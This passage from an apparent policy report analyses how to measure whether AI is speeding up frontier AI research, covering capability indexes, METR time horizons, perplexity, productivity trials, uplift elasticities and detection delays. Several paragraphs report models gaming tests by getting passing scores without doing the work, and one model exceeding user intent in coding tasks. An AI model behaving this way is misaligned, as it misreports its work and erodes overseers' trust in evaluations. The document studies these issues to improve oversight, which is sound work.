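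On this scale, the pace had already doubled before 2026. The shift to reasoning models would have crossed a threshold that compared today's pace with the pace before 2024. Crossing a threshold that used 2025 as its baseline would require a doubling time of under two months. METR had suggested the faster trend in its original report, but from only six data points.

The measure has become less certain as models have improved. Mythos Preview was already at the limit of METR's tests, and a horizon of "16 hours or more" cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive.

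Automatic scoring adds another doubt. METR's *Notes* page describes a test in which software maintainers reviewed code by recent AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. This may not affect the trend much if the proportion stays about the same across models, but the trend will look too fast if newer models have improved more at passing tests than at writing usable code.

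Cheating causes a similar problem because the tester has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves four properly, fails three, and gets a passing score on the other three without doing the work. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. If the odds of success fall by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time a task doubles in length, these rates put the horizon at about 6, 10 and 14 hours. The highest figure is one and a quarter doublings above the lowest, which is more than four months of progress at the recent rate.

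None of these choices is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Discarding runs that involve cheating can mislead, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that later in 2026 the strongest models began either to exceed the range METR can measure or to undermine the test by cheating.

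Testers need a rule in advance for how to treat runs that may involve cheating by models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it still rarely did so. This is not the same as cheating on a test, but a tester would want to read the runs before accepting the score. The safest practice is to publish the horizon under each treatment of these runs, and to consider a speed-up established only if it appears under all of them.

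### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that number gives the perplexity. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

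*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki argues that the many abilities of modern AI come mostly from one process, training a system to predict or compress text, so how fast that process improves is key to understanding the rest. Perplexity also has a practical advantage over benchmarks, which need replacing once models score 100%.

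The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, much as Anthropic had done with its index. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then 14%. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and training, would have suggested a slowdown. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the chart as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining can still improve models.

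Models can improve while loss hardly changes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's progress is now seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. People who used both models would still have noticed improvements. Those gains came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

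Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference is about a year and a half of progress that the loss doesn't reflect.

The slow period also makes the recent change look larger. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If so, the ratio of 7.1 partly reflects a catch-up after a stall. Fitting one line through both periods might be fairer, but it would also hide any real acceleration.

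The measurement itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each longer token is harder to predict, so loss per token can change even if the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for it. He also notes that the sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits. He adds that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

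On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it to limit development. He argues that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to get their gains from reinforcement learning instead, which brings its own alignment problems.

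The first objection matters most for measuring pace, and it is hard to answer. The other two apply once a company has a reason to keep its loss high, so they would not count against using loss as one piece of evidence among several.

OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but the benchmark indexes, ECI and METR's own MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about this discrepancy. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output. Loss measures how well a raw model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its normal research, so the discrepancy remains largely unexplained.

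### How much computing a given result takes

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power it takes to reach the same performance as before. If a training run needed 100 units of computing last year and a better method needs 50 today, efficiency has doubled. The measure is attractive for a threshold because it excludes gains from adding chips.

Efficiency is hard to measure because researchers must infer it from models that differ in many ways at once. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The pace could have doubled, with the halving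 time falling from fourteen months to seven, and both halving times would still lie within the 95% range.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on whether better data counts as an algorithmic improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Without the data, it grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year.

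The experiments were much smaller than a frontier training run and used public methods, so the figures may not apply inside a leading company. They compared models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data. A company could run the same experiment with its own past recipes and datasets, which would probably be more informative than an estimate based on published models. It would need to do so at several scales, because a method that halves the computing needed in a small run may save a smaller or larger share in a large one.

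### Ruling out a speed-up and establishing one

The capability index is the best of these measures for ruling out a speed-up. Anthropic used it this way for Mythos Preview, reasoning that AI cannot be causing an acceleration if general capabilities are not accelerating. This reasoning works for a threshold based on the observed pace of progress, but not for one that compares the observed pace with the pace expected without AI.

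An index also rules out a doubling only if its whole plausible range is below two and it includes enough hard benchmarks to place the newest models. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, is consistent with either a doubling or no doubling. If a company reports "no clear evidence of a doubling" from such a range, that is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the measurement is too imprecise to rule one out.

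Loss measurements cannot rule out a speed-up, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss stayed nearly flat. Time-horizon measurements can rule one out only while the tests still contain tasks that the best models usually fail. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency have ranges too wide to rule out much.

Establishing a speed-up is harder. An index can do it if the ratio exceeds two at every reasonable breakpoint, the lower end of the error range also exceeds two, and several new models in a row have stayed on the steeper line. No published reading for Anthropic meets all three conditions. A time horizon could add limited support, because both measures mostly use well-defined tasks that a computer can score and could therefore be wrong in the same direction. Loss has different weaknesses, so agreement between loss and an index would be more convincing. Loss alone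 can establish only that pretraining has sped up, as OpenAI's apparently has.

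## Working out how much of a speed-up AI caused

Most of the pace thresholds apply only if AI caused the speed-up, and no capability index can show that. Someone has to compare the company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI. The cleanest comparison assumes the same company, months, people and computing power, but no help from AI. The progress multiplier is the actual pace divided by the pace without AI. If a company's models gained 15 points this year and would have gained 10 without AI, the multiplier is 1.5.

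Comparing the pace of research with an earlier year's does not measure the speed-up AI caused, because headcount, tooling and computing power change too, as Anthropic notes in its system card for Mythos Preview. These other causes are large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Human ideas also speed up research, but their effect is harder to measure. A researcher may find a better training method in any month, and every later model benefits.

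Readers can also easily misread a percentage, such as METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. AI can be the main cause of a doubling in pace without having doubled the pace itself. Suppose the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

As a company reorganizes its work around AI, it becomes harder to observe how fast that work would go without AI. In 2023 most researchers worked without AI, so their pace could be observed directly. At Anthropic, Claude has now written much of the code, engineers spend their days directing and reviewing its work, and teams choose projects that suit agents. If Anthropic switched Claude off for a week, its staff would have to work with unfamiliar code that no person wrote. The test would measure that disruption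 more than AI's contribution, because a company that had never had AI would have hired and organized itself differently.

"The same computing power" also needs to be defined. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without AI, those chips would be free for experiments, so a reviewer who assumes they would sit idle will overestimate the speed-up from AI. Sales of AI also pay for more chips, and holding computing power fixed leaves that effect out. This is probably the right choice for a threshold about automated research, but a drafter should make it deliberately.

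### What happened when METR took the AI away

METR has tried to measure directly how long work takes without AI. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they were about to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to make them faster. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity.

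Those AI tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because most of the newer evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more than this. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI.

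Some developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% admitted holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

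A trial can miss a large saving if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. AI cuts her total from 70 hours to 52, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts METR's results for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, the adjusted speed-up is only about 20%. This estimate covers open-source work with late-2025 tools, so it doesn't establish the speed-up inside an AI company a year later, but it is far below the multiples that staff report.

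METR is considering other designs. It could set the tasks itself instead of letting developers choose them, or run shorter and better-paid trials. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of the most enthusiastic AI users would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

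The newer figures come from a survey that METR (2026) reported in May 2026. Technical workers put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times (the medians for different questions) and the change in their speed at 3 times. They estimated the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The gain in speed exceeds the gain in value partly because people use AI for work they would never have done by hand, like Claude's 800 software fixes at Anthropic. In a separate analysis of coding agent records, METR (2026) found large time savings but treated them as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Value is the better quantity to ask about for a threshold.

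### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's own estimate of productivity uplift is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic believes the true figure is a bit lower. It wrote in the system card that fourfold uplift still meant an overall progress multiplier below 2, and that doubling progress through productivity uplift would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

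Nobody outside could tell from the card what "fourfold" meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several possibilities:

- Staff with AI achieve as much as they would by working four times as fast at everything, meetings included, without it.
- They achieve as much as a company with four times as many similar people and no AI.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
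- AI does some large fraction of the work, such as three quarters of it.

These are very different claims. Having four times as many people is worth less than having the same people work four times as fast, because more people get in each other's way. Last week's work may also include a good deal that nobody would have done without AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed with low confidence that AI actually made people work about 1.55 times as fast.

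Kwa gets a number in between from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is the square root of the product of their code and their other work. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output, even if AI helps only with coding.

That is above the twofold limit that Amdahl's law would set, because the law assumes that each project needs fixed amounts of code and thought. If that were true, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, yet they merge eight times as much. Either extra code can partly replace other work, for example when someone runs ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code isn't worth having.

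Kwa takes seriously the second possibility, that AI writes longer code for the same job. A very uncertain estimate from METR's first trial is that the code is 1.83 times as long. The eightfold increase would then be 4.4-fold, and uplift would be around 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

Uplift describes researchers, so a further step is needed to reach the pace of progress. The simplest formula is

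multiplier = uplift^e,

where e is the elasticity of progress, the percentage change in the pace for a 1% change in research labour. If e were 1, doubling the researchers' output would double progress. It is normally lower, because research also needs computing power to test ideas.

Anthropic did not give its value of e in the card, but we can calculate one from its statements. If it takes fortyfold uplift to double progress, then 40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. If e is the same at fourfold uplift, the multiplier there is 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With e = 0.5, it would be exactly 2. Anthropic has not published the 0.19 or the 1.3.

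Redwood Research uses a slightly longer formula. It assumes that progress in algorithms depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, so fourfold uplift speeds up that progress about 2.15 times. It also assumes that better algorithms produce two thirds of all AI progress and that the rest comes from bigger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up. The overall multiplier is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75.

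Another way to estimate e is to look at spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, the elasticity of its research effort with respect to any input equals that input's share of spending. If another dollar spent on researchers would add more to research than another dollar spent on chips, the company would shift money from chips to researchers. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay, which suggests an e of about 1/3.

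| Assumption | Multiplier at fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.19, implied by Anthropic's statements | 1.3 | 40 |
| e = 1/3, from the share of spending on pay | 1.6 | 8 |
| Redwood Research's formula | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| e = 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Redwood Research doubts that a company whose staff worked 40 times as fast would only double its progress. It considers exponents on labour between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible. In its formula, doubling progress requires uplift of about 21 with an exponent of 0.3 and about 4 with an exponent of 0.7. Anthropic's figure of 40 is above that range. Anthropic may have meant only that answers to a loosely worded survey would have to reach 40, which is more believable but much less useful.

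The method based on spending is attractive because an auditor can check payroll and invoices. But the rule holds only for small changes, and a fourfold uplift is large. The rule also concerns research effort, and progress will increase less than effort does if good ideas are getting harder to find.

A company should publish its value for the exponent e before it surveys its staff, whichever method it uses. Otherwise it can choose e after seeing the uplift, and the table shows that this choice alone can decide the verdict.

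### When computing power is the limit

A constant e may itself be wrong. Suppose half of a project's time goes on people's work and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. By Amdahl's law, uplift of u cuts the project to 0.5/u + 0.5 of its old time, and

multiplier = 2u / (1 + u).

A fourfold uplift gives a speed-up of 1.6, and a fortyfold uplift gives 1.95. However large the uplift, the speed-up stays below 2 unless the company also gets more chips or finds ways to need fewer experiments.

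In this case the elasticity, e, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 by the time uplift reaches four. A company that measured e early, when AI helped only a little, would find 0.5 and wrongly predict that fourfold uplift would double its progress. Estimates of e should therefore have an expiry date.

How much AI speeds up research depends partly on how far research labour can replace computing power. A clever researcher might need one well-designed experiment where a careless one needs five, but that one experiment still has to be run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of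 computing. Above 1, labour and computing can largely replace each other, while at 0, extra labour or computing is no use without more of the other.

The estimate was 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with the other, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models differ in what counts as an input. In the first, it is raw computing power, which has become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies have bought much more of it. In the second, it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. Those experiments have become more expensive because the best AI models keep growing.

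If labour and computing matter equally, fourfold uplift would multiply the pace by about 2.3 under the first estimate and leave it unchanged under the second. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. They call this their coarsest variable and warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

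Chips also affect how much credit AI gets. Take the same project, half work and half waiting, and suppose the company doubles its chips, which halves the waiting. These are the resulting speeds:

| | Old chips | Twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1.33 |
| Fourfold uplift | 1.6 | 2.67 |

With the old chips, AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast. With twice the chips, the same AI makes progress 2.67 / 1.33 = 2 times as fast, because researchers spend less of their time waiting. The company has therefore reached an AI-caused doubling by buying chips. Two reviewers could reach different verdicts without either making an arithmetic error, if one removed AI from today's company and the other added it to last year's, which had half the chips. The threshold should specify that the speed-up is calculated with today's chips.

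Kwa worries about the opposite problem, that a rule counting only the speed-up caused by AI can hide a very large overall speed-up. With Redwood Research's exponents for algorithms alone, uplift of about 3.5 doubles the pace of research. If computing power also grows eightfold over two years, research is going about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reaches a factor of 2. Anyone worried that governments and safety teams will fall behind would want to know about the speed-up before then.

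The multiplier also doesn't establish whether the acceleration will feed on itself, and Anthropic's current wording requires that this seem likely. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, gaining one point on Epoch AI's capability index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and efficiency rises in step with research effort. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold between the two releases, each point made research about 9% more productive (1.09^16 is about 4), which is less than the 15% required.

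They think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below 15%. They also think the return per point is rising, so an average over the past year and a half may understate the current return.

### Anthropic's explanation for the Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic had to work out what had caused a speed-up when the slope ratio for Mythos Preview came out between 1.86 and 4.3. It decided that AI had not caused a doubling, and gave what it called "four independent reasons". Outsiders can check some of these reasons much more fully than others.

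Anthropic's most direct reason is that people made the breakthroughs. It interviewed the staff involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. This is strong evidence if true, but it is also the reason Anthropic can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic wrote that outside reviewers had received more detail and referred readers to its section on external testing, which describes tests of the model's abilities but gives no reviewer's opinion on who made the breakthroughs.

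A reviewer with access to project documents and code histories could do better than repeat the interviews, by checking when each idea first appeared and how many experiments the team ran before it worked. Interviews alone can mislead because a researcher can honestly claim an idea as her own even if she would have reached it months later without AI debugging her experiments. METR's first trial showed that honest people can be wrong about how much AI helped them.

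Anthropic also argued that the measurement reflects the effect of earlier models. Those models helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused the bend in the trend, the model under assessment would not be responsible. The dates support this. An early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so it can't have done much to produce the jump. But as Redwood Research points out, if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic's argument might show that a particular model didn't cause the speed-up, but it does little to show that the company is below a threshold for its overall pace.

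The third reason is the uplift calculation. An outsider can easily redo the arithmetic but can't check the inputs, because the card omits the survey question, the individual answers, and the elasticity. Publishing these would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models, so this is the easiest of the four to fix.

Anthropic followed up early claims from staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, because it investigated only the positive claims. Checking only those claims can only lower the estimate of AI's contribution. A fair check would also look for unmentioned AI help in some of the advances that staff credited to people.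 The card doesn't describe any of the claims, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic was too strict.

The four reasons are also less independent than Anthropic suggests, because all except the one about dates depend heavily on what its staff said about their own work. Its conclusion may well be right, and Redwood Research's lower guess about uplift is consistent with that, but an outsider in April still had to take most of the evidence on trust.

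Anthropic's later statements were not much easier to check. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the model's ability to accelerate Anthropic's research as "in line with current trends" and reported that METR's testing was consistent with its overall assessment. But if AI is already speeding up the trend, a model can match it and still add to the acceleration.

### Other ways to find the cause

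A company could trace the origin of its main advances routinely, not only after a surprising result. Cunningham and colleagues include the share of technical advances that AI produces among the figures they most want companies to publish. The company would first list the year's largest efficiency gains, so that no one could leave out the awkward cases, and then look up who proposed, built and tested each one.

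The multiplier depends on the share of gains that AI produced and on how many of those gains people would have found without it. If AI produced 40% of the gains and people would have found none of them, progress without AI would have been 60% of what it was, and the multiplier is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If people would have found half of them, the multiplier falls to 1.25. If AI also sped up the advances credited to people, the multiplier is higher. But tracing is the only one of these methods that works after the event, so a company can use it even if it planned no experiment.

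Withholding AI from randomly chosen teams would in principle be the most convincing test, but it would be expensive, and Anthropic's researchers would probably dislike it even more than METR's developers did. The result would also be imprecise. Suppose research teams typically differ in output by a factor of two, and the company puts ten teams in each group. If the teams with AI were 1.6 times as productive, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.9, which includes both no effect and well over a doubling. Comparing each team with its own earlier record would narrow the interval somewhat.

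Comparing teams with and without AI can also be misleading because the teams affect each other. A team without AI still benefits from tools that the other teams built with it, which makes AI look less useful than it is. If the teams with AI take more than their share of the chips, the others slow down, and AI looks more useful than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and computing power to measure how progress responds to each. They accept that this is expensive, and propose varying the amount of AI labour instead. Some teams might get half the usual budget for agents and others double. Far fewer people should refuse to take part, because nobody would have to give up AI. A company could also, more cheaply, ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. An auditor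 could request these estimates right away, but they would only be the managers' opinions.

Staggered access to new models is probably the best compromise. When a new model is ready for internal use, the company gives it to a random half of its teams and to the rest four weeks later. Anthropic has already delayed internal access to a model, holding Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use it widely. A four-week delay is a much bigger sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, but a smaller one than giving up AI.

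However, staggered access compares a new model with the previous one rather than with no AI, so a company would have to multiply the results over several releases to estimate the total speed-up. Six models that each added 10% would give 1.1^6, or about 1.8. Four weeks may also be too short for people to learn what a new model is good for. But the gain from one model to the next is what Cunningham and colleagues use in their test for a self-sustaining loop. Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so a 15% gain in research productivity between them would have met their condition.

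Outsiders who can't run experiments inside a company can compare companies with each other. Chan and colleagues think third parties could estimate researcher numbers and the distribution of computing power from public sources, which would allow some correction for the obvious differences. If two companies grew at similar rates and only one relied heavily on agents, any extra progress it made would be some evidence that AI sped it up. But there are few frontier companies, they all use AI for research, and they release models at different stages of development. A comparison also cancels out anything the companies share, including an industry-wide speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell when METR included other companies' models, which could mean either that AI did less for Anthropic than it seemed or that AI was speeding up every company.

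## Acting in time when the evidence comes late

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November, about thirteen months after the pace picked up. At double speed, that is more than two years of progress at the old pace. Nobody could have recognised the change in its first weeks, and Cotra notes that the pace may at first have risen for a mix of reasons, with AI becoming the main one later. Still, a warning that comes a year after the change is not much use if most safeguards take two years to prepare.

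### Where the time goes

The wait has four parts: the effect delay, the detection delay, the decision delay and the safeguard delay.

The effect delay is the time between staff starting to use a model and its help showing up in a better successor. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. When Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, nobody had yet observed what the model would contribute to later ones. Its successor, Mythos 5, came out in June, so anyone who wanted to see the effect on a finished model had to wait more than three months.

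The detection delay is the time a real speed-up takes to stand out from measurement error. It is usually several months.

The decision delay is the time between the evidence and a determination. For a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October, 67 days later. The report includes reviews by an internal team and by METR, which probably explain some of the delay. Anthropic was faster the next summer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, its report covered the period to 15 July 2026 and was published on 14 August, 30 days later. But METR didn't publish its review of the section on automated research until 5 November. By the time the public read that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, those models were at least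 sixteen weeks old.

The safeguard delay lasts until the protections work. Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Although the filters already existed, The Next Web reports that they did not run on the company's contractor chats until April 2026, eleven months later. Security against the most capable attackers would take years.

Suppose detection takes four months, the decision one month and the safeguards six. The company then goes eleven months without adequate protection. If the pace has doubled, AI advances as much in that time as it would have in 22 months at the old pace. Deciding instantly would cut those 22 months by two, while having the safeguards ready would cut them by twelve. The company can start building the safeguards before anyone has proved a speed-up.

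### What a lagging indicator costs

OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest case of a threshold that depends on a lagging indicator. Its pace condition requires progress at five times the 2024 speed for "several months". If that means six months, AI makes 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 speed before the company has to halt.

Critics have estimated about three years of progress. The difference is small and easy to explain, since a company would not reach five times its old speed overnight. If the pace rose evenly from one to five times the old speed over two months, it would average three, adding another six months of progress. A slower rise would add much more. If it took a year, AI would advance three years before the six months began.

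A company on that slower climb would double its pace after three months. A threshold set at a doubling could apply then, if someone noticed at once. OpenAI's condition would not be met for another fifteen months. In that time, AI would make about as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace (2.6 years' worth during the rest of the climb and 2.5 during the six months at full speed).

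Anthropic's February 2026 wording set the threshold at two years of progress in one. If the company waited the whole year to confirm it, AI would have advanced one year more than people had planned for. Under OpenAI's condition, AI would get two years ahead of those plans, in half the time. Anthropic's current wording can apply sooner than either because it has no minimum duration and also counts an expected pace, though the timing then depends on one company's forecast.

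A waiting period is useful because one unusually good model can look like a permanent change of pace. But if progress is five times as fast as before, each extra month spent waiting for certainty allows as much progress as five months did at the old speed.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, and each model's score has a 95% range of three points either way. If the company's pace suddenly doubles, its models will have gained 2t points after t months instead of t, so the speed-up accounts for t of those points.

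To find it, someone has to subtract an old score from a new one, and both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The speed-up exceeds this after 4.2 months. By then AI has advanced about eight and a half months at the old pace.

The calculation generously assumes that everyone knows the old pace exactly and when it changed, and that the company has a new model to score at the right moment. Even then, the chance of seeing the speed-up at 4.2 months is only 50%, because error in the scores can hide it. Reaching a 90% chance takes about seven months. Scoring several models at each end would average out some of the error, but few companies have several record-setting models at once. The numbers used in the calculation are realistic, since Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 1.2 points a month.

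Smaller speed-ups take longer to detect. If the pace rises by half instead of doubling, the wait grows to eight and a half months. Less precise measurements also lengthen the wait. If each score were uncertain by six points, even a doubling would take eight and a half months to show. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure just as they improve quickly, so measurement error is a practical worry.

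### Models that never come up for release

Many checks happen only when a company is about to release a model. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track models that companies used internally. Anthropic's policy in April 2026 similarly required the company to update its risk analysis if it released a significantly more capable model. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks by the time it published that update.

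Outside reviews can fall further behind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that its conclusions did not apply to the stronger Mythos Preview. By the time METR published the review on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks.

Some models are never released. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company uses it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A model that writes code and produces training data can speed up research even if no customer ever uses it. The public learned about Model 2 because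 Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule, every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Tests of a released model can also understate what the same model can do for its developer. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that companies can run their AI with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users get. An afternoon of testing the public version will not show what the developer can do by running thousands of copies for a month.

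### Lower levels and safety buffers

A drafter could start the duty at a lower level. This makes more sense for thresholds based on what models can do, which testers can examine before progress speeds up, than for thresholds based on pace. Small speed-ups take a long time to show, so a company that waits for clear evidence of a 1.5-fold pace may wait longer than one that looks for a doubling. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher was a lower-level capability threshold, and the company dropped it in 2026.

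Clymer and colleagues suggest strengthening controls in small steps as AI takes over more of the work. Each ruling would then matter less, but the company would have to make more of them and would probably spend money protecting models that turn out not to need it.

Another option is a safety buffer, so that the duty starts before a model becomes dangerous. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous.

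Anthropic gave this up in October 2024. It disclosed that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

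A buffer measured in computing power also gives less time when progress is faster. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold, so sixfold growth takes ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or nearly ten months. At double the pace, it takes less than five months, which is too short if the safeguards need eight.

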